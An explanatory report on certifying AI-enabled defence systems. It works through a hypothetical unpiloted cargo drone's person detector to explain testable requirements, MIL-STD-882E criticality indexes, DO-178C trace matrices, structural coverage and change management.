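# Requirements traceability and independent test assurance for certifying AI in defence systems

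## What certifying a defence system involves

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated limits. In defence, the system may be an aircraft, a radio network or software, and the body is usually an office inside the armed forces or the defence ministry. The officials who sign seldom run the tests themselves, so they depend on a record of each requirement, how it was checked, and the result. Engineers call this record-keeping requirements traceability. Independent testing means people other than the builder do some of the checking.

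Requirements traceability and independent test assurance are decades older than machine learning, and the armed forces now have to apply both to AI. The US defence department (the Department of Defense in older documents, the Department of War since late 2025) has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the detailed public guidance is American. Britain has a counterpart in JSP 936, which *Laying the Groundwork* (Ministry of Defence, 2025) describes as the ministry's principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

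### A drone that must not land on anyone

A hypothetical cargo drone carries supplies to small outposts and lands without a pilot. It must abort its landing when a person is in the landing zone. A camera points at the ground, and an image model (software trained on example pictures) labels each frame "person" or "no person". When the label is "person", ordinary flight-control code aborts the landing.

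The requirement allows at most 1% missed detections per approach. An approach counts as a miss if a person is in the zone and the drone does not detect them in time to abort. The limit applies separately in clear daytime conditions, at night, and in dust or snow. Testers call each of these sets of conditions a stratum (plural strata), and a good record in one does not make up for a bad record in another.

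A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or must never do, written so that someone can check whether the system meets it. The landing rule is a requirement because it has a number, a unit to count in and a list of conditions. "The drone shall be safe around people" is too vague to be one, because no test could show whether the drone meets it.

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. For the drone, that means making enough approaches in each stratum with somebody in the zone and counting the misses. Validation is checking that the system, and the requirements themselves, serve the real use. This includes checking whether the outposts get heavy rain, which none of the three strata covers, and whether a soldier asleep under a tarpaulin counts as a person. A drone that aborted every landing would never deliver a crate, but it would pass verification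 of this requirement because it would have no misses.

"Validation" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Machine-learning developers call the examples they use to tune a model during training "validation data", and good results on those examples are only weak evidence that the model serves its users. Both senses appear in the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's main guidance for government teams that test AI.

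### When software is safety-critical

In *System Safety*, Fairley, Pyster and Squires write that safety, in the most general sense, is freedom from harm. The engineering discipline has a more modest aim, which the US military standard they quote defines as "acceptable risk" within the constraints of effectiveness, time and cost. Certifying a cargo drone therefore does not mean declaring it harmless.

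Software is safety-critical when a wrong, late or missing output could contribute to death, serious injury or comparable loss. This depends as much on how the software is used as on the software itself. An image model that misses a person while counting warehouse workers makes a staffing report inaccurate, but the same error can kill someone when the model is checking a landing zone with no pilot watching. The amount of analysis and testing the software must undergo, called the level of rigour, depends on how much harm it could cause and how much control it has.

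The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. A pilot who sees a person on the ground can compensate for a poor detector. Without a pilot, any flaw the developer and testers overlooked remains when the drone enters service.

### The order of work, and who does it

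| Step | Who does it | In the landing example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Safety engineers from the developer and the programme office | List the ways the drone could hurt someone, including a descent onto an undetected person |
| Requirements | Programme office, with the military users | Set the 1% limit and the three strata |
| Design | Developer | Choose the camera and the image model, and wire the model's output to the abort command |
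| Developer testing | Developer | Run the model on pictures and the drone on trial approaches |
| Independent testing | Government developmental testers, then operational testers | Check the 1% limit, then watch ordinary supply troops use the drone at realistic sites |
| Decision | Certifying authority | Approve, refuse, or approve with limits such as "daylight only" |

The developer is normally a contractor. The programme office is the government team that buys the system and answers for its cost and schedule.

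Hazard analysis comes first because many safety requirements come from it. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, includes a functional hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what happens if each function fails. The answer is fairly obvious for "detect a person", but examining more routine functions, such as measuring the drone's altitude, can reveal hazards that nobody had considered.

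Whether to use AI is a design choice. In both guidebooks, the Department of Defense treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and AI as one way to carry it out. The landing rule limits missed detections regardless of the detection method, so a developer who met the limit with a heat sensor and a fixed threshold would also comply.

US defence testing is mainly of two kinds, developmental and operational. Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish the mission with it in realistic conditions, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains in a chapter on the US Air Force. Combat systems also undergo live-fire testing of how well they survive attack and how lethal they are.

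A certifier needs to know who conducted a test, and the label "developmental" is not enough to tell. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, contractors and the government both conduct developmental testing, but only the government conducts operational testing. A developmental test report on the drone could therefore come from the company that built it. The programme office, which wants the drone to succeed, traditionally writes the master test plan.

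For aircraft, developmental testing used to finish before operational testing began. A system that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee concluded that this division fails for AI, since developers have to retrain and retest models as conditions in the field change. The steps in the table are best read as showing what each step depends on. A programme may repeat them many times, but however fast it does so, it needs a requirement before it can test and results before it can decide.

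The rules are changing. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) sets general test policy, but *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) has replaced its parts on operational and live-fire testing. In November 2025, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense ordered less test oversight and leaner test requirements. In January 2026, a new joint process for setting military requirements replaced the old one, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the department's acquisition university. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, officials planned to revise the policies on weapon testing and systems engineering by the end of the year.

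### One drone, several certificates

The drone will need several certifications, administered by different authorities. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook lists safety, cybersecurity and software assurance, and joint interoperability, meaning that the system works with the other services' equipment. Other certifications depend on the platform or mission, such as airworthiness for an aircraft. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action falls under a separate directive, DoDD 3000.09, which does not apply to an unarmed cargo drone. If the team tests the drone in a simulator, the simulator needs its own accreditation, an official finding that it is acceptable for that purpose.

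Different offices can assess the same weakness differently. If the developer's example pictures contain very few people in snow, safety and airworthiness reviewers would both have to ask whether that gap creates a hazard and what the developer has done about it. Cybersecurity reviewers would check the same pictures for data poisoning, which is deliberate corruption of the examples. They might correctly approve the pictures, but that approval would not show whether the drone can detect a person in a snowstorm. When a supplier describes a system as "certified", it is worth asking who certified it and for what.

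### How a trained model differs from written code

The part of the drone that stops the descent when the "person" label arrives is hand-written code, so an inspector can find the lines, read them and test each branch. The same is true of older forms of AI that chain together if-then rules, which the Department of Defense regards, for testing purposes, as "just software". To build a trained model, developers instead gather a large number of pictures, label each one, and run a process that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce its errors. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and in general no single one has a plain meaning such as "helmet" or "arm". No line of code corresponds to "detect a person", because the code describes how to combine the parameters and could be identical in a model that detects lorries.

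A certifier can learn little about the behaviour that matters by reading a trained model's code, so the training examples need checking too. The National Academies committee thought it certain that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data. It is also harder to choose which conditions to test. Testers of a conventional aircraft can measure at a few speeds and assume smooth behaviour in between, because they know from physics where the exceptions lie, such as near the speed of sound. For most trained models, no theory identifies these exceptions. A small change in an image can flip the output, and failures may be scattered among ordinary conditions rather than concentrated at the extremes. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to characterise worst-case performance separately from average performance, often with different methods.

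### Two meanings of "traceable"

A programme can be traceable in one sense and not at all in the other. In requirements work, traceability consists of trace links, which are recorded connections between two items, such as the landing requirement and the test that checks it. Someone who follows the links from the 1% limit should find the specific landing approaches tested, the weather in each, and the results.

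The other sense comes from "Traceable", one of the five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020. Under this principle, relevant personnel should understand the technology and how it was developed, and the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent and auditable. Testers often see this applied through model cards and data cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, its known weaknesses and the origin of its data. The drone's developer could produce excellent cards without linking the landing requirement to a single test, or could tie every requirement to a result without recording where the pictures came from.

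The principle still stands, but its force is doubtful. Defense One (2026) reported that the department's AI strategy of January 2026 discussed responsible AI under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". In October 2026 ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* described the principles as adopted, alongside a strategy that prioritises speed. The six tenets meant to put responsible AI into practice rest on a memo, which the director of GAO's review told reporters is "not a department instruction". Officials on four of the ten projects in that review said their requirements did not align with the tenets. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, but 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan were also still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight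 office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

Part of this record-keeping now has firmer backing from an instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction directs teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and gives "traceability of AI-driven components" as a purpose. Traceability here again means keeping auditable records. Such a record could identify which AI tool wrote part of the drone's abort code, but it would not show whether anyone had tested the abort at night.

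## Setting the level of rigour and writing requirements that can be tested

The landing rule began as a line in a hazard analysis. Safety engineers recorded a hazard (the drone descends while someone is underneath), the accident it could lead to (a death) and the possible causes, including a detector that fails to detect the person. They then looked for ways to prevent the accident. The US system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks the options by effectiveness. The most effective is a design that removes the hazard, such as delivery to a fenced pad that nobody can enter. Next are design changes that make the accident rarer or less severe, then engineered features that interrupt it, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. A programme should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone for a hazard that could kill, so an order to stand clear would not be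 enough. The detector and its abort command are an engineered feature, and the landing rule sets how well they must work.

*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' guide to applying the standard, has engineers tag each safety requirement by its relation to the hazard. A requirement to descend to a given point can contribute to the hazard, while a requirement to abort mitigates it. The team then defines how it will verify and validate each tagged requirement. This is best done early, because a requirement that nobody can check is easier to rewrite before the developer has built anything.

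### Severity, control and the criticality index

Engineers normally rate a risk by combining how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. They can estimate how often a motor fails from the record of similar motors, but new software has no such record. For software, MIL-STD-882E therefore replaces likelihood with the degree of control the software has.

Severity has four categories. An accident is Catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss working days or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is Negligible. The first three categories also cover environmental damage that is more than minimal, each with its own threshold.

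The control categories run from 1 to 5:

- **Autonomous:** the software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can detect a fault and step in before the accident.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software has control but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or it displays a warning on which an operator must act at once.
- **Redundant fault tolerant:** a person or another system must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
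- **Influential:** the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information.

Engineers look up the two categories in a matrix to find the software criticality index, where 1 demands the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
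|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. At index 3 that testing must be in-depth, and the programme must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

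The drone's person detector has index 1. A missed detection could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. The drone lands with no pilot and no second safeguard, so the software is Autonomous. Giving a remote supervisor a video link and enough time to intervene would make the software Semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1.

The index sets a minimum amount of work and does not measure risk. A programme can leave some of the work undone, but it must record the consequence. For index 1 software, the programme manager must document a High risk and decide whether to pay for the missing tasks or seek formal acceptance of that risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts the risk.

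### Why a trained model does not fit the scheme

The code analysis at index 1 is difficult to carry out on a trained model. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) examined this problem for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. A usual method is to test whether each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own. This works for the drone's hand-written abort code, but a trained model has no such list of conditions. For some models, testers could in theory try every possible input, but the computing time makes this almost impossible even for small systems. Nagy and colleagues concluded that a programme probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for an AI function whose failure could be catastrophic.

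Until better analysis methods exist, they recommend giving the model less control. Moving a function with catastrophic consequences into category 3 gives it an index of 2, which does not require code analysis. For the drone, this might mean adding an independent heat sensor and having a soldier confirm each landing.

This is sound advice if the added safeguards work. But the lower index does not improve the model, and a soldier who confirms every landing out of habit adds little protection. An outpost may also have nobody to spare. In the running example, the programme office keeps the unattended landing, so the index remains 1. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities guide does let a programme tailor the tasks if the acquirer and the developer both approve. Both usually want the system in service, so a certifier should ask which tasks they dropped and what replaced them.

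MIL-STD-882E offers little help with AI. Its 2012 text is still in force with one amendment, Change 1, listed as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which dealt with harm to civilians. In October 2023, a speaker at a conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. A year later, the Department of Defense reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group had not yet recommended whether to revise it, cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or combine the two. If the department chose revision, it would issue an edition called 882F, and later 882G.

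In May 2026 an instruction from the Department of the Air Force (2026) for one of its test complexes still cited MIL-STD-882E with Change 1. Local rules can change what the standard's risk ratings mean. At that complex, a Serious risk counts as Medium for hazards in general but as High for software. Anyone comparing two safety reports needs to know which risk matrix each one used.

### What the US Army changed for AI

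The safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command certifies that equipment is safe for soldiers to use. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, described how the office was adapting its risk assessment to AI. Most of the changes by then were to the hazard analysis, and the severity and control criteria were still to come.

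The office classifies AI systems by how much they decide, from assisting a person, through working as a teammate, to acting by themselves. At the highest level, 3B, nobody can override the system's decisions. Mutuel expected the office to receive systems up to level 3A, where a person still can. If nobody can override the drone's decision to land, the drone belongs in 3B, which is beyond what the office was preparing for.

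Mutuel also identified seven safety concerns in the life of a model. Four arise before there is a finished product to test: hazards in the data, whether training covers the situations relevant to safety, limits on pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller), and independence between the models used for training and for testing. The other three are the thoroughness of the final checks, the operating domain, and feedback on risks found in service. Safety engineers can review these points where code analysis fails.

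The office adopted system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for the hazard analysis. The team first lists the losses that matter to the people affected. It then maps who or what controls each part of the system, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could come about. The method can find hazards in which no component has failed. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, all of which apply to the drone's abort command. The software might fail to command an abort when someone is in the zone. It might command one when climbing is dangerous, for instance with a helicopter overhead. It might command the abort too late, or end it too soon and resume the descent onto the same person. The landing rule covers only missing and late aborts, so the programme needs further requirements for the other two.

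Mutuel reported that applying STPA to the Army's future helicopter programmes revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases spanning several disciplines. The presentation gave no counts or comparison with conventional analysis, so it is hard to judge how much STPA added. Mutuel called STPA an avenue, "but not a complete solution". The office had also begun to update its software safety regulation, 385-17. Mutuel marked several steps of the process for adaptation but gave no new thresholds, so developers have no Army rule for what should replace code analysis at index 1.

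### From a safety target to a number for the model

The level of rigour determines how much checking a model gets, but not how often it may be wrong. Civil aviation has traditionally set a numerical limit on failures for hardware and a level of rigour for software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a component containing a trained model needs both. Such a model always gives the same answer to the same image, but the images vary in use, so its errors occur at some rate.

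Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A camera films the ground ahead and a neural network looks for the sign in each image. The derivation has four steps:

1. The safety assessment rates a faulty alert as minor, because the pilots are also watching for signs, and permits one per 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures in the parts combine into a failure of the whole, divides this allowance among the components. The sign detector may fail on 4 flights in 10,000. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.
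3. The detector has 12 images in which to find the sign while the aircraft can still stop. This number follows from the taxiing speed, the braking power and the pilot's reaction time. The software confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images show it, so 7 misses defeat it.
4. If *p* is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and each image is independent of the others, the chance of at least 7 misses is the sum of C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ for *i* from 7 to 12. C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

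A system that is allowed to overlook 2 signs in 10,000 can thus use a model that misses the sign in 1 image out of 10. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which Pai acknowledges is false. The images come from one camera moments apart, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. Pai argues that the assumption is used only to set the requirements, which testers must then verify on realistic sequences of images, including the limit for the whole taxi operation.

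That condition is essential. A model could detect nine signs perfectly and miss the tenth in all 12 images. It would meet the limit of 0.1 per image but miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Only a test on whole sequences would reveal this failure.

Other assumptions that favour the model are that the camera works normally, no data is corrupted in transit, and nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. Pai leaves out false detections and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The miss rate must also stay constant, but it will change if the airports or the weather change.

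The same reasoning shows why the drone's limit applies to whole approaches. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures while there is still time to abort, and a single "person" label is enough to trigger the abort. If misses were independent, the model could have a 63% chance of missing the person in each picture and still meet the 1% limit, because 0.63 to the power of ten is about 0.01. But a soldier in white clothing on snow may be invisible in all ten. Counting whole approaches avoids assuming independence, but it makes testing more expensive.

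To work out the risk to people under the 1% limit, the programme also needs to know how often someone is in the zone. If this happens on 1 approach in 1,000, a 1% miss rate leads to one descent onto an undetected person in 100,000 approaches. MIL-STD-882E generally reserves its lowest probability level, apart from the one for eliminated hazards, for probabilities below one in a million, so the hazard would still rate as Serious or High. To get below one in a million, the programme would have to cut the miss rate to under 0.1% or keep people out of the zone ten times more reliably. Such figures also need a stated period of exposure, as the Department of the Air Force instruction requires, because a small risk per landing can become a large one over a drone's service life.

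### Four faults in AI requirements

A requirement that sets a numerical limit is testable only if people agree on what the number counts. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook also includes affordability as a consideration, because small changes in conditions can alter an AI system's results and force testers to try many more cases. For example, a limit of 2 misses in 10,000 approaches would be clear, but too expensive for most programmes to check by flying.

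The table shows four common faults as they might appear in the landing rule.

| Fault | Faulty version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| No stated operating domain | "The drone shall detect people in the landing zone." | "The 1% limit applies in clear daytime conditions, at night, and in dust or snow, as the domain table defines them. The drone shall not land in other conditions." |
| An average where the worst case matters | "The drone shall miss people on at most 1% of all approaches." | "The drone shall miss people on at most 1% of approaches in each stratum. A better result in one stratum shall not offset a worse result in another." |
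| Comparison with a human | "The drone shall detect people as well as a pilot does." | "The drone shall miss people on at most 1% of approaches in each stratum, whatever a pilot would have achieved." |
| No rule for scoring | "Missed detections shall not exceed 1%." | "An approach with a person in the zone counts as a miss if the drone does not detect them in time to abort. Misses shall not exceed 1% of such approaches in each stratum." |

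**The operating domain.** The operating domain is the set of conditions of place, weather, light, target and use within which a system is claimed to work. Its boundaries should be things a tester can observe. For the drone it might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Open ground at an outpost | Rooftops, ships' decks |
| Light | Day (sun above the horizon) and night (sun below it) | None |
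| Weather | Clear air; dust in the air; snow falling or on the ground | Heavy rain, fog |
| Target | A person in any posture, at least a quarter of the body visible from above | A person who is wholly covered |
| Use | Normal descent onto a zone chosen in advance | Emergency descent |

The entries in the right-hand column create further work. If the drone must not land in heavy rain, it must be able to recognise heavy rain. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found the same need in the car industry, where functions now have to detect when a vehicle enters or leaves its domain. The industry has no standard way to describe a domain and no agreement on how much detail to include. Pai would also record how often each condition occurs, because a model's error rate depends on the mix of images it receives. Pai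 would include abnormal and extreme inputs as well as ordinary ones.

The target is the hardest part to define. Shahbeigi and Hawkins say that nobody can completely specify the concept "pedestrian". They favour partial specifications, which fix what engineers can define and rely on in-service monitoring to cover some of the rest. "At least a quarter of the body" is one such specification. It excludes a soldier asleep under a tarpaulin, who is still in danger, so the programme has to protect that soldier by some other means.

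A limit averaged over all approaches lets easy daytime approaches make up for failures in snow. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, fuller measurements will let programmes trade a shortfall in one area against better-than-required performance in another, as long as the mission still succeeds, which makes this fault more tempting. Such a trade may be reasonable for range or speed, but in the landing rule it would expose people at snowy outposts to more danger because the drone does well in sunshine, so the corrected version rules it out. Each stratum's result is still an average over the approaches within it, so if the hazard analysis suggests that dust and snow cause different failures, the programme should put them in separate strata.

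The guidebook explains why the requirement "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous. It could refer to peak or average performance, to the best human or a typical one, or to how rarely each performs badly. Human results also vary from person to person, especially on the tasks that programmes tend to give to AI, and small changes in the surroundings can shift a model's results. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on whether a system meets the requirement.

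Human performance can still help in choosing a limit. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite research on automated driving that uses human vision as the standard. If a driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the model should too. This comparison can be tested because the researchers tied it to specific changes in the image. The drone's programme office could likewise measure how often pilots miss people in recorded approaches, use the result to choose a limit, and write only that limit into the requirement.

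Without a scoring rule, a tester has to decide during the trial whether a late detection counts. The landing rule settles this. It is stricter than recall, a common measure of the share of targets a model finds, because recall counts late detections the same as timely ones. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite work showing that neither high nor low recall translates directly into safe or unsafe operation.

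The rule must also state who decides whether a person was really there. In one experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Spotting a person in a landing zone is probably easier than sorting web pages, but disagreement over even 1% of approaches would be as large as the limit. The drone's testers can avoid most disagreement by placing people or dummies at surveyed positions and recording them before each approach. They should also decide in advance what to do when the drone aborts for an unrelated reason, such as a low battery. That approach gives no evidence about the detector, so it is fair to exclude and repeat it.

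## Tracing each requirement to its tests and results

Once the landing rule has a limit and a scoring rule, the programme has to link the landing rule to the software that carries it out and the tests that check it. The hand-written abort code is easier to trace because engineers have traced such code for decades. The image model also needs links to its data and training.

The best-known procedure comes from DO-178C, a civil aviation standard for airborne software that RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It sets objectives and lets the developer choose the methods. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which runs from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where the software does not affect safety. These levels serve the same purpose as the criticality index in MIL-STD-882E, but the scales do not match exactly.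 Civil rules for large aircraft generally reserve "catastrophic" for failures that kill several people, while the military standard also uses it for failures that kill one.

Civil authorities do not normally certify military aircraft, so DO-178C does not bind a defence programme automatically. A programme adopts it when the contract requires it, or when the military airworthiness authority accepts it as a way to show that the software is fit to fly. This is often practical because many avionics suppliers already work to DO-178C for civil customers, and a military drone may have to share civil airspace. The programme still carries out hazard analysis and risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E. In the running example, the contract requires Level A for the abort code.

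### From requirement to result

DO-178C requires trace links, readable in both directions, along a chain that starts with what the whole system must do and ends with a recorded test result. For the drone, one chain looks like this:

1. **System requirement:** the drone aborts its landing when a person is in the zone.
2. **High-level requirement**, which states what the software must do: during descent, command an abort within 0.3 seconds of receiving a "person" label.
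3. **Low-level requirement**, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from: every 0.05 seconds, read the newest label and command an abort if the drone is descending and the label is "person".
4. **Source code:** the function `decide_abort`.
5. **Test case**, which sets the inputs and the expected result: supply a "person" label during descent and expect an abort command within 0.3 seconds.
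6. **Test procedure**, which gives the steps for running the case: load the software on a bench computer, start a simulated descent, send the label at a height of 20 metres and record when the command appears.
7. **Result:** on build 12 of the software, the command appeared after 0.25 seconds, a pass.

Each test case links to the requirements as well as to the code. If a tester took the expected result from the code, the test would show only that the code runs as written, not whether it meets the requirements.

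Following the chain forwards, from requirement to result, reveals requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and following it backwards reveals code and tests that serve no requirement. For most classes of software, NASA's rule on tracing, *SWE-052*, adds links from software requirements to hazards and to non-conformances, which are records of where the software failed to comply. With these links, the certifier could find every test related to the drone descending onto a person, and see whether any that passed are linked to a known defect.

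In practice, the number of requirements in a chain grows quickly. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) describe a case study in which they built software to Level B to steer a drone away from other aircraft. They turned 19 system requirements into 14 high-level requirements, added two more along the way, and ended up with 37 low-level requirements.

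The team called the two additions derived requirements. The term normally means requirements that arise during design and have no direct parent among the higher-level requirements, but the team wrote these two before design began and linked them to system requirements. The team had written the high-level requirements in a formal language and used a program to search for situations that violated them. The program found one in which the software recognised a collision threat but did not manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when to start a manoeuvre, and another did not specify which of several threats to handle first. The team rewrote both and added the derived requirements to fill the remaining gap.

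Derived requirements are normal, but they can introduce behaviour that the safety engineers have never considered. DO-178C therefore requires the developer to send them back to the people responsible for system safety.

### A trace matrix for the abort code

A trace matrix puts all the links in one table. The one below covers the drone's abort code partway through development. The second and third system requirements come from the hazard analysis, which found that an abort could end too soon or send the drone climbing into a helicopter.

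| System requirement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Abort when a person is in the zone | H1: Command an abort within 0.3 s of a "person" label | L1: Check the newest label every 0.05 s during descent | `decide_abort` | T1 | Pass |
| S2: Do not resume a descent onto a person | H2: Resume only after 10 s without a "person" label | L2: Restart the 10 s timer at each "person" label | `hold_off` | T2 | Pass |
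| S3: Do not climb into other aircraft | H3: Hover if traffic is less than 100 m above | L3: Compare the reported height of traffic with the drone's own | `choose_escape` | **None** | **None** |
| S4: Keep a record of every abort | H4: Store the time, height and label | L4: Write the record before the climb begins | `log_abort` | T4 | Pass |
| **None (derived)** | H5: Abort if no label arrives for 0.5 s | L5: Restart the 0.5 s timer at each label | `decide_abort` | T5 | Pass |
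| **None** | **None** | **None** | `auto_resume` | **None** | **None** |

The third row lists requirements and code but no test. All four existing tests passed, so a summary that gave only the pass rate would hide this gap. To close it, a tester writes T3, which reports a helicopter 60 metres above the drone during an abort and expects a hover. A second part of the test puts the helicopter 150 metres above and expects a climb, since software that always hovered would pass the first part. Writing T3 fills the empty test cell, but the result cell stays empty until somebody runs the test. If the test fails, the programme links the defect to H3 and tests again after the repair.

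**The orphan function.** In the last row, `auto_resume` is an orphan because it doesn't trace back to any requirement. NASA recommends that the project team and assurance staff discuss whether an orphan is needed and, if it is, add the missing requirement. Here the team finds that the function came from an older parcel drone and restarts the descent 30 seconds after any abort, even if the person is still there. The team deletes it and reruns the tests on the new build. Inventing a requirement to fill the cell would have made the matrix look complete but left a dangerous function in the drone.

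H5, the derived requirement, also has no parent, but it is needed because the designers put the image model on a separate computer. If that computer crashes, the drone has to stop descending. The team records this design decision in the empty cell and sends H5 to the safety engineers, who might ask what happens if the computer fails on every approach and the drone runs out of battery while aborting.

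The function `decide_abort` appears twice because it serves two requirements, and one requirement can also need several functions or tests. NASA recommends that each requirement have a unique identifier and appear only once, preferably with its text, and that a named person maintain the matrix throughout the project.

### Structural coverage

The matrix links `decide_abort` to two tests, but those tests may have run only part of its code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests ran. A tool usually adds markers to the code, runs the tests and reports which markers the tests reached.

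DO-178C requires more thorough test coverage at higher software levels. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself (modified condition/decision coverage).

Suppose `decide_abort` contains a decision with three conditions: abort if the drone is descending, and either the newest label is "person" or no label has arrived for 0.5 seconds. Four tests are enough:

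| Test | Descending? | "Person" label? | No label for 0.5 s? | Abort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The outcome changes between tests 1 and 2, which differ only in whether the drone is descending. It also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the label, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in whether the label is missing.

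Test 1 alone would execute the abort command, which is enough for statement coverage. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for decision coverage. But labels arrive normally in both tests, so a fault in the 0.5-second check could go unnoticed. Testing all eight combinations of conditions would also work here, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, while modified condition/decision coverage can need as few as 11 tests.

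Suppose the programmer forgot the missing-label condition. The code would contain only two conditions, and three tests would give it full coverage at Level A. The coverage tool cannot report a condition that is not in the code. But a test written from H5 would fail, because the drone would keep descending without labels.

For this reason, testers write and run the requirements-based tests first and measure coverage afterwards. Any code the tests did not run then needs an explanation. The tests may have missed part of a requirement, or a requirement may be missing. The code may be a leftover such as `auto_resume`, or a feature that the developer has deliberately switched off in this version. If a tester writes an extra test just to reach the remaining lines, the percentage rises but nobody learns why the code is there. NASA's *SWE-066*, which covers software testing, warns that even 100% coverage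 does not guarantee that the code is correct or show that the requirements are right.

### When something changes

Trials show that the drone needs more height to stop than its designers expected, so the programme office shortens the time limit in H1 from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds. Requirements tools commonly mark a link as suspect when the item at either end changes. Changing H1 makes its links to S1, L1 and T1 suspect, and a reviewer has to decide whether each still holds.

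The developer then speeds up `decide_abort`. That function also handles missing labels, so the link to H5 becomes suspect too, and testers have to rerun T5 as well as T1. Without the matrix, they could easily have overlooked T5, because nobody had changed the missing-label rule.

Rerunning the tests is not always enough, because the reviewer may first have to correct an expected result. T1 as originally written accepts anything up to 0.3 seconds, and build 12 took 0.25 seconds to command an abort. If the developer had forgotten to change the code, T1 would still have passed even though the software no longer met its requirement. The record should also name the build and the version of the requirement, because a pass on build 12 is not evidence about build 13.

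A change can also have effects that the links don't show. For example, a faster `decide_abort` might use more processor time and delay `log_abort`, even though the matrix doesn't link the two. For tests on a bench computer, it makes sense to rerun them all. The links are more useful for choosing which flight tests to repeat, since those cost far more. Whichever tests are chosen, NASA wants testers to confirm after every update that the hazard controls still work.

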